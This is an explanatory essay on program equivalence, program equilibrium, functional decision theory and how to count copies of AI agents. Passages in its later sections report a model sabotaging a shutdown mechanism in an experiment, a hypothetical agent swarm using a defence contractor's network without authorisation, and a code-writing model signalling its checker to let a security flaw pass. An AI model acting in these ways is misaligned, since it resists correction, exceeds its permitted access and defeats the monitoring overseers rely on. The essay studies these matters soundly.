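A program can compare two texts character by character, which takes no longer than reading them. No program can do the same for functions in every case. To see why, take any program M and write two more:

```
Zero(n):  return 0

Wait(n):  run M
          return 0
```

If M eventually stops, Wait returns 0 for every input, so it computes the same function as Zero. If M runs forever, Wait never returns. A program that could always determine whether two programs compute the same function could therefore determine whether any given M stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Computing the same function as S is such a property.

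The theorem rules out a general method, but we can still settle many particular cases. P1 and P3 agree for n = 1. If they agree for some n, then P1 adds n + 1 to get the next result, and n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is what P3 returns for n + 1. So they agree for every n. S has only two possible signals, so if it always gives an answer, two test runs reveal its whole function. Forty lamps, each on or off, would give more than a trillion inputs to test. For such cases, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to critics of functional decision theory, recommends searching hard, across a wide variety of inputs, for one on which the programs differ. If none turns up, we can provisionally treat the programs as equivalent over the region we tested.

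The difficulty also affects agents that choose by proving theorems about their world. An agent with limited time may find a proof about one program but miss the corresponding proof about another program that computes the same function. It can then fail to notice that a predictor's answer depends on its own choice.

### Cooperating with one's own text

Because texts are easy to compare, players can base an agreement on them. Suppose the two selfish inhabitants who want the ten coins in the hall each have a programmer who submits a program. Each program receives the other's text and returns "share" or "grab". As before, if both share, each inhabitant gets 5 coins; if both grab, they fight and each ends up with 3; and a lone grabber gets all 10. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard studied such games in the 1980s. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of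 programs where neither programmer could do better by submitting a different one.

One program that several people discovered independently goes by the name CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(other):  if other == my own text:  return share
                   otherwise:                return grab
```

CliqueBot can contain instructions for reconstructing its own text, so nobody has to supply it. If both programmers submit CliqueBot, both programs share. If the east programmer submits anything else, the west program grabs, and the east inhabitant gets at most 3 coins. Neither programmer can gain by deviating, so selfish players can share the coins even if they play only once.

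If the west programmer adds a comment or even a single space to CliqueBot, the texts no longer match, so both programs grab. Each inhabitant loses 2 coins because of an edit that didn't change the program's logic.

Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 how programs can cooperate without having identical texts. Their FairBot looks for a proof about the other program's behaviour:

```
FairBot(other):  if there is a proof that other(FairBot) = share:  return share
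                 otherwise:                                        return grab
```

Two FairBots share with each other, even though each shares only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both FairBots share. If X is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other shares and so will share, which makes X true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove X, and both FairBots share. A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, and in 2019 Andrew Critch extended the result to programs with limited resources.

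Two FairBots still share if one contains an extra comment, because the comment does not change what anyone can prove about the program's output. FairBot also shares with a program that always shares, although the two compute different functions and would treat a program that always grabs differently. FairBot's test depends only on what the other program returns when given FairBot's text, the only input it receives in this game. The test is therefore closest to the loosest of the four standards.

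A program can simulate the other program instead of proving what it will do. But two programs that each ran the other and copied its answer would never finish, because each run would start another. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that shares without running the other with a small probability, such as 1 per cent, and otherwise runs the other and copies its answer. If both programmers submit this program, the chain of runs almost certainly ends at one that shares without starting another, so both programs share. A program that always grabs would get only 3.07 coins on average against Oesterheld's program, the same as a grabber in the simulated game.

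None of these programs has to determine whether it and its counterpart are one agent. The two CliqueBots have the same text, but their programmers chose them separately and have different goals. Each programmer has a reason to submit CliqueBot even if they regard the other player as a stranger.

### Same text, different meaning

Two programs with the same text compute the same function only if the text is complete. Suppose S contains a single instruction:

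```
S(signal):  return rule(signal)
```

Here `rule` is an unbound reference, a name that the text uses but does not define. If `rule` means "press when the lamp is on" in the east and "press when the lamp is off" in the west, then S has the same text in both rooms but responds to a lit lamp in opposite ways. A dishonest programmer could exploit this against CliqueBot by submitting a copy of its text but defining `share` to mean "grab" for that copy. The original would find a matching text and share, and the copy would take all ten coins. The text standard therefore has to cover every definition that a program relies on.

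In an online discussion of world programs, one participant proposed keeping the agent and its world separate by using a compiler's check for unbound references, which looks for a definition of every name. The world program would receive the agent's strategy as an input and could not refer to the agent's choices in any other way.

Another participant asked how anyone could enforce the rule against a disguised copy. Someone could copy the agent's code, rename its symbols, scramble it, and put it in the world program inside several layers of simulated hardware. Part of the world would then still compute the agent's output, though none of the names would refer to the agent. The first participant replied that this could not happen, because the world program exists before the strategy does. The objector answered that the copyist needs only the agent's code, which exists before anyone knows what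 strategy it will choose.

The objector has the stronger case, at least if the theory is meant to apply to worlds that nobody designed for it. The compiler's check can reveal that a program's text depends on something outside it, but it cannot establish that a self-contained text is not the agent's program written differently. Rice's theorem implies that no check could do so in every case. An agent in a world not designed for the theory therefore has to discover its copies by reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the world program might contain two differently written routines, one for the prediction and one for the choice. An agent that can prove both equivalent to its own code can choose as if the world program called it by name twice.

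### Two calculators

When a predictor is a brain or a machine whose program nobody has written down, someone has to work out what it computes. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that no physical fact settles what it computes. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If you enter 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows –4.

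Suppose a calculator from a foreign land displays the same answers as ours but with the opposite sign. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two calculators compute different functions. But if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators compute the same function and only write the answer differently. Since nothing inside the machines has to change between these two cases, MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs your algorithm also depends on how we interpret its symbols. Under functional decision theory, you choose the output of the function you compute, so you would then take one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

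He also anticipates an answer based on theories of physical computation. Most of these theories match physical states with computational ones, and they usually allow many matches for the same process, so some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. When evaluating a choice, the agent would then have to suppose that the economy would be different too, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant.

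A commenter on MacAskill's essay replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate each into the other, and that this is all the theory needs. If your simulation answers in French, you can treat "une boîte" as "one box". *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes the idea precise. Two functions f and g are isomorphic if there is a reversible relabelling r of their inputs and outputs such that, for every input x:

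```
r(f(x)) = g(r(x))
```

For the calculators, r keeps the inputs the same and adds or removes a minus sign in the outputs. This is true however anyone interprets the minus sign.

Relabelling alone is too permissive. If only one input occurs, we can relabel any output as any other, and a program that presses the button becomes isomorphic to one that leaves it alone. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* therefore adds that an isomorphism matters only if the agent can exploit it. To do so, the agent must understand how changes in its choices would correspond to changes in the other process, and what it could gain from that. Nobody has found such a connection between a brain and the US economy. A match that we could write down only after observing both processes would not help the agent choose.

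The agent in this proposal starts with the choice that causal decision theory recommends. It then looks for isomorphisms, weighs each by the probability that it is real, and changes its choice only if it expects to do better. In the hall, the causal choice is to grab, which yields 3 coins if the other inhabitant also grabs. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the other's decisions matching its own. Sharing then yields an expected 5p coins, since the agent gets 5 if they match and nothing if they don't and the other grabs. It should share if p is above 0.6.

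Under this proposal, similarity is a matter of evidence and degree. An exact copy is the easiest case. Other examples are two chess engines that always pick the same move, and two negotiators from the same culture who respond alike to a low offer but otherwise have little in common. Agents with different abilities to detect such matches will make different choices in the same situation, a drawback that is accepted in the proposal.

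In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) raises the problem again for programs that are merely similar. He asks whether, if his algorithm had a different output, his brother's would too, or that of an almost exact copy of him. He thinks there is no fact about this. Since a predictor will rarely run an exact simulation, he concludes that functional decision theory gives no clear advice even in Newcomb's problem.

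One reader answered with an example in which the dependence can be proved. Twins play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. They run the same program, written in two languages that differ only in that capital and small letters have swapped roles. Suppose the program in the red room cooperates. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record of its computation gives another valid record, so it would also cooperate in the blue room. Translating it into the other language doesn't change its behaviour, so the twin in the blue room cooperates too. By the same reasoning, if the twin in the red room defects, the other defects.

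This shows that one output can follow from another even when the notation differs. But the proof works only if the program treats the two colours alike and there is an exact rule for translating one language into the other, which nobody has for two brothers. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that a full statement of functional decision theory would need a theory of "algorithmic similarity".

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, agrees that this is a serious challenge but thinks it is not unique to decision theory. Anyone who believes that suffering depends on which computations take place already needs facts about which computation a brain performs. This comparison doesn't solve the problem, and Demski accepts that a good theory should not imply that nearly every process runs countless algorithms at once.

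### Supposing that a function had another output

Even if it is certain that both rooms compute the same function, it is unclear how an agent should use this fact. Suppose S returns 0 for "lamp on". To compare its options, S has to work out what would happen if it returned 1. But if S is a fixed mathematical function, it could not have returned 1, just as 7 times 8 could not have been 57.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that such suppositions make sense. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that S had returned 1 implies that the total in the altered house would have been −2 coins, but also that it would have been a million. Someone who supposes this while remaining certain of basic arithmetic also has incoherent beliefs, because the arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Schwarz also asks what happens to the function's other outputs.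 If supposing a different answer to "lamp on" also changed the answer to "lamp off", S might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

MacAskill has a similar worry about a sum that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example, 6288 + 1048 = 7336. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which the sum is false, the laws of nature fail along with the mathematics, and he ends up with a world that has no atoms and no value.

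Kocurek replies that the supposition is often ordinary. The number of coins in the hall could have been eleven even though it is in fact ten, whereas ten itself could not have been eleven. Similarly, "the agent's decision algorithm" can refer to whatever algorithm the agent might have had. Schwarz himself asks why the theory does not use a similar supposition, that one is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. Kocurek argues that this reading still favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem and suits human beings better, since we rarely know which function describes our decisions.

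An agent that is certain which function it computes still has to make the impossible supposition, and Kocurek notes that an artificial agent with access to its source code might be such an agent. He suggests that when it supposes that the function has a different output, it temporarily reinterprets the terms it uses to state the supposition. A theorist who describes the agent from outside can keep the usual meanings and the laws of probability throughout. Kocurek admits that this leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable. Demski mentions another approach, logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He says it has so far produced something closer to evidential reasoning than to the suppositions that functional decision theory needs.

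On Kocurek's ordinary reading, we suppose that the east room had contained a different program, and it matters how the two rooms' programs came to be alike. If the world program calls a single program for both rooms, the west room would also have had a different program. But if two programmers had independently written the same text, the west program would have been the same. On the impossible reading, we suppose that the function itself is different, so the programs' origin doesn't matter because both rooms compute that function.

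### Matches by luck

Two outputs can agree even if neither influences the other. MacAskill imagines a predictor who looks only at nationality, having noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. If every Scot did take one box, the predictor's guesses about Scots would always match their choices. But a Scot who decided to take both boxes would still find the million, because the decision would not change the guess. Several commenters on MacAskill's essay think functional decision theory rightly recommends taking both boxes here. Matching outputs are therefore not enough to make two programs count as one. The predictor runs nothing like the Scot's program, though, and it is harder to say whether two programs that match perfectly by chance count as one.

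*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a case where two programs match by chance. Omega has a huge but finite set of programs that each answer "one box" or "two boxes". It runs one at random and puts a million dollars in the closed box if the answer is "one box". A programmer submits a program from the same set, called the player. The player chooses between taking only the closed box and taking both boxes, the other of which holds the usual thousand dollars. Every program has a number. The player receives its own number and that of the program Omega drew, while the drawn program receives its own number twice. If the player's two numbers are equal, Omega happened to draw an exact copy of the player and gave it the same input.

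A player that sees equal numbers seems to be in the standard Newcomb problem. If it takes one box, its copy has done the same and it gets a million. If it takes both, it gets only a thousand, so it would prefer to take one box.

The programmer can compare two programs that differ only when the numbers are equal. Matcher takes one box in that case and both boxes otherwise, while Taker always takes both.

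| Program that Omega draws | Payoff if the programmer submits Matcher | Payoff if the programmer submits Taker |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Taker | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Any other | the same | the same |

Taker never does worse than Matcher, and it does $1,000 better if Omega draws Matcher. The programmer should therefore submit a program that takes both boxes even when it sees equal numbers. One commenter objected that the expected gain is unfathomably small, because Omega is so unlikely to draw either program. But the same conflict arises if the set contains only these two programs, in which case Matcher earns $500,500 on average and Taker earns $501,000.

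The player and the programmer disagree because they hold different things fixed. The player takes it as given that Omega has drawn its copy, and asks what it and the copy should do. The programmer knows that Omega's draw does not depend on which program they submit. Submitting Matcher does not add a one-boxer to the set, since Matcher and Taker are both already in it. The conflict disappears with an ordinary predictor, because it examines the submitted program and a different program would lead to a different prediction.

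The argument that a player might be a simulation also favours taking only one box. The program that Omega draws always sees equal numbers, but the player almost never does. So a run that sees equal numbers should be almost certain that it is the drawn program, and that its answer determines whether the closed box contains a million.

*Lucky Omega Problem*, a later version by the same writer, replaces the boxes with a form of the prisoner's dilemma. The programmer has written a general agent that pursues the programmer's interests in any problem. Omega selects a random program as the agent's opponent. The agent receives a truthful "yes" or "no" on whether the two programs have the same source code, while the random program always receives "yes". The programmer gets nothing if only the agent cooperates, more if neither does, more still if both do, and most if only the random program cooperates.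 Although a match is very unlikely, the agent receives "yes".

Three ways of reasoning lead the agent to cooperate. A causal reasoner unsure which run it is will conclude that it is probably the random program, whose cooperation always benefits the programmer. An agent that regards itself as a function will conclude that it certainly controls the random program and perhaps its own side too. An agent that thinks its choice is tied to those of all programs with the same decision procedure will want all of them to cooperate. But if the agent follows the policy the programmer would have chosen in advance, as UDT1.1 recommends, it refuses to cooperate. Whatever Omega draws, a program that never cooperates earns at least as much as any other, and it earns more than a program that cooperates on "yes" if Omega draws that program.

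Even someone who accepts one of the first three arguments has to agree that the programmer should have submitted a program that always refuses. That program does not reason, yet it would serve the programmer better than an agent designed to pursue the programmer's interests, even though nobody was trying to predict either of them.

A commenter thinks there is no deeper fact here. The agent can maximise expected utility using its probabilities from before or after it learns that the programs match, and the two methods lead to different acts. He prefers the later probabilities, partly because the programmer could have submitted a program that simply refuses and chose not to. Another commenter prefers the policy's answer and sees nothing strange about it.

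A random program that happens to match the submitted one meets all four standards, including sameness of text, so anyone who counts agents by comparing programs has to count one agent, as in the original house. The programmer has a reason to count two, because editing the submitted program would leave the random one unchanged. An infinite universe would contain exact copies of a person, and these also match by luck, since nobody made them from that person.

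## Counting agents by goals, memory or responsibility

Some writers count agents by asking which runs pursue a common goal, which continue the same memory, or who is responsible for what the runs do, rather than by comparing programs or counting runs. Most of their examples are copies of AI models.

A language model produces text by applying its weights, a large set of numbers fixed during training, to the whole conversation so far. The same weights can serve many conversations at once because the computers store each conversation's text and intermediate results separately.

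A language model's program consists of its weights and the code that applies them, and its input is the text of a conversation. The program runs once for each new word or part of a word, so counting each run as an agent gives hundreds of agents in one long answer. Counting machines works no better. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note that one chip may process several conversations in parallel, while a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas and then to one in California.

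### Bundles of beliefs and desires

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI agent improve its slow internet connection. The agent, a future version of Anthropic's model Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. One of the AI systems must have approved this, but some of them no longer exist and the records do not show which one it was. The original Claude and its copies could be counted as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

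To hold a human responsible for an AI agent's action, a court only has to trace the action to an owner. Arbel and colleagues think this will not be enough, since owners cannot watch every decision their agents make. They argue that the law will also have to deter the agents themselves, and that a penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals. They therefore adopt a principle of psychological individuation, which means counting agents by identifying coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. The beliefs and desires in a bundle work together to produce actions, an idea they trace to John Locke. A group of programs can meet this standard without being conscious, as long as it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal.

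Arbel and colleagues use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why goals matter. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, or hand her money to Betty before a court can take it. Only punishing both will deter them, and Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should treat these twins as a single agent. But a court could punish both as conspirators and still count two people, so the example supports the weaker conclusion that a penalty has to reach everyone who shares the goal.

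If each of the eighteen Claudes wants the connection to be fast and does not mind which of them makes it fast, they are like the second pair of twins and form one agent. If each wants to be the one that fixes the connection, their goals are indexical and there are eighteen agents. Beliefs complicate the count, because a copy that has tested the router and a copy that has surveyed nearby networks know different things. No single bundle contains both sets of beliefs until the copies exchange reports. This matters to someone asking who knew that the network belonged to a contractor, though someone who only wants to deter the copies could ignore it.

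Arbel and colleagues admit that the bundles are very hard to find in such a swarm. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues infer from a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials, and models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. The evidence is weak because the message also made the shutdown sound permanent, which alone might explain the difference.

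### A company that answers for its copies

Because the bundles are hard to find, Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity that courts could hold responsible without counting agents first. Identifiable humans would own this "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI systems would run it. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Any system that held its secret digital key could act for it and issue narrower permissions to others. The original Claude could let one copy inspect the network settings without changing them, and let another spend up to $100. Anything a system did with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's act, and the A-corp's assets would be at risk if the act caused harm.

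Arbel and colleagues also expect these companies to sort AI systems by their goals. An AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve anything, and the system that holds the key may lose those resources if it gives wide powers to a system with other goals. Claude could safely share the key with an exact copy if it only wants users to get help, but not if it wants to be the one who helps them. Companies that gave power to the wrong systems would run out of money, so the surviving companies should have fairly coherent goals.

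This is a prediction about markets that do not exist yet. Human companies can survive for years with managers who work against one another, and A-corps might too. A company run by eighteen rival copies would still be one defendant, so the proposal would give courts a number they could use even where counting agents by their psychology gives a different one.

### One copy under three rules

If the law can treat eighteen copies as one company, it could presumably also treat them differently. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) tests how far this freedom goes in a simulated economy. Sixteen providers each have a route-planning program, and the simulation makes an exact copy of each program. Eight customers post 64 paid tasks, which compete for four slots of computing time. The simulation runs three times, each time with a different rule for what a copy owns and owes.

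| | New supplier | Licensed capacity | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| Who owes the work | The copy | A temporary executor | The original and its copy jointly |
| Who receives the payment | The copy | The original provider | Whichever of them does the work |
| Participants at the end | 40 | 24, plus 64 executors | 40 |

Under the licensing rule, copying does not add a participant. A temporary executor with no account of its own carries out each task and then disappears. Under the successor rule, the copy inherits the original's standing commitment but not its money or its later history. When either completes a task they both owe, the other no longer owes it.

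All 64 tasks succeeded under each rule, and the same planners received the same slots, found the same routes and finished at the same times. The technical records were identical, so nobody could tell from them whether the economy had 24 participants or 40.

The number of participants is therefore a matter of convention, like the number of companies that make up a family business. In the house with the two lamps, we could open one bank account for both rooms, or one for each, without changing a line of S.

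Gurney and Morstatter acknowledge that their simulation has no bearing on efficiency, incentives or realism. It ran all three rules on shared software, and payment did not affect how the planners worked, so the matching records are not surprising. Since no task failed, the simulation never tested the joint duty. If a copy had failed, only that copy would have owed the customer anything under the first rule, whereas the original would still have owed the work under the successor rule. Planners with their own goals might have behaved differently once they knew this, and the records would then have differed.

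The simulation also can't show that the number of choices or goals is a matter of convention. A participant in it is a holder of accounts, rights and duties, and one person can hold two accounts without becoming two decision-makers.

### Memory and the authority to continue

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that memory connects the runs of a language model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks that successive runs share only the transcript and the weights, that this is too little for any lasting individual, and that the impression of one is an illusion.

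Beckmann and Butlin reply that later runs also use intermediate results that earlier runs stored. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the line began. The stored results carried this representation forward and influenced each word until "rabbit" appeared. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the stored results, and might end the line with "habit". They conclude that switching models produces a new mind. David Chalmers, by contrast, counts one individual throughout, because each model takes over the conversation from the one before.

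The stored results depend more on the transcript than this reply implies. When a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rebuilds them from the transcript almost exactly. Beckmann and Butlin allow that a single instance may continue through such a move. If so, the transcript and the weights were enough to preserve it. Two servers could also rebuild the same conversation at once, and each would have an equal claim to its memories.

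Memory and goals can give different counts even within one conversation. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, questions about a model's own experience gradually moved it away from its helpful character, until it claimed to be conscious. If an agent is a stretch of conversation with coherent values, a new agent has replaced the old one. Counting by memory gives only one agent, because the new character can draw on everything the old one stored. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. He kept his memories, and people usually say that he survived. They also take seriously the view that a character is one mind wherever the model adopts it. On that view, the helpful assistant is one mind in all its conversations, although no memory connects them.

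Both copies have the original's memories, so memory can't determine which of them continues it. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) say this depends on which copy has the authority to continue. They describe a long-lived AI agent as a record of its identity, a private memory, and a body of code, prompts and tools. Its model and computer can be replaced. One of their agents moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, and kept its identity, its memory and the records of 22 earlier tasks. On Zhao and Zhao's account, the agent continues through a change of model, whereas Beckmann and Butlin think such a change ends a mind.

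If someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same name and past, but the system Zhao and Zhao describe lets only one act as the sole continuation. Each transfer of authority raises a number that identifies the current holder, and the system rejects work from a copy with an older number. The other copy can run as a replica or become a descendant with its own identity. This works only among copies that use the system, and Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that it cannot stop a detached copy that has its own working passwords.

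Authority can also be divided among copies of an agent. If an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors and each inherits the whole allowance, together they can spend 200. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore treats every copy as a separate principal, or holder of authority, even if the copies are identical byte for byte. The successors divide whatever the parent has left. A parent that has spent 20 units could leave 50 to one successor and 30 to the other. Restoring an old version of the agent later creates another principal, but does not give back the money the old version spent.

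Under this rule, an agent gains no spending power by being copied. Two hundred copies would be two hundred principals, but they could still spend only 100 units between them. The rule doesn't settle whether they would also make two hundred separate choices. Zhu and Wang's software made the intended decision in all 32 prepared cases, so the rule seems workable, at least on that scale.

### Copies before and after different inputs

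*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, an online post about AI safety, lists further things that two AI systems may share, including weights, context and training incentives. These distinctions matter for collusion. Suppose a model writes some code and then checks it for security flaws. If the request for a check follows the code, the checking runs can use intermediate results from the writing runs, which might contain a signal to let a flaw pass. If a new instruction comes before everything else, the checker still has the same weights and reads the same code, but it cannot use those results.

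Counting by incentives can separate agents that have the same weights and context. A single model might play the red, blue and green players in a game while its training rewards each colour for its own score, which gives the three players different incentives. Models from two companies could also share incentives but not weights, if they take turns at a task and receive a joint reward.

We can test all these criteria on a model that copies itself together with its whole conversation. At first, the copies have received the same input. Then, as in an example from Arbel and colleagues, one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen.

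| What makes copies one agent | Just after copying | After the different instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent goals | One agent if neither cares which copy succeeds, otherwise two | One if any flight will do, two if each insists on its own destination |
| Same weights | One | One |
| Same context | One | Two, with a common past |
| Same training incentive | One if training rewards them together | One if training rewards them together |
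| Memory and authority to continue | One continuation and one replica | The same, unless the replica becomes independent |
| Own share of authority | Two | Two |
| Legal responsibility | One if they act for the same company | One if they act for the same company |

The new instructions can change the count only if we count by goals or by context. Counting by weights gives one agent either way, but it also gives one agent for all the conversations that strangers are having with the same model. Counting by context separates the copies at the first differing word, even if the difference is trivial. Goals seem a better guide here, because copies can share a goal despite trivial differences in context, but not if their goals specify different destinations. But counting by goals can also group systems that have nothing else in common, such as a Claude and a GPT whose goal is to book any flight.

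Authority does not depend on what the copies have read, so the replica has the same authority after the instructions as before, but its memory changes. Deleting the replica immediately after copying would lose nothing that the other copy lacks, while deleting it a year later would destroy a year of memories. Zhao and Zhao leave open how to merge memories that have diverged.

A comment under the post on different senses of sameness proposes another criterion, "revealed identity", which depends on whether an AI thinks of another as itself and cooperates with it accordingly. This is hard to apply to new copies, because exact duplicates act alike whatever they think of each other. Once they receive different instructions, one could cooperate while the other doesn't, so continued cooperation is better evidence that they treat each other as one agent. Even then, two strangers who both want any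 flight might cooperate just as well.
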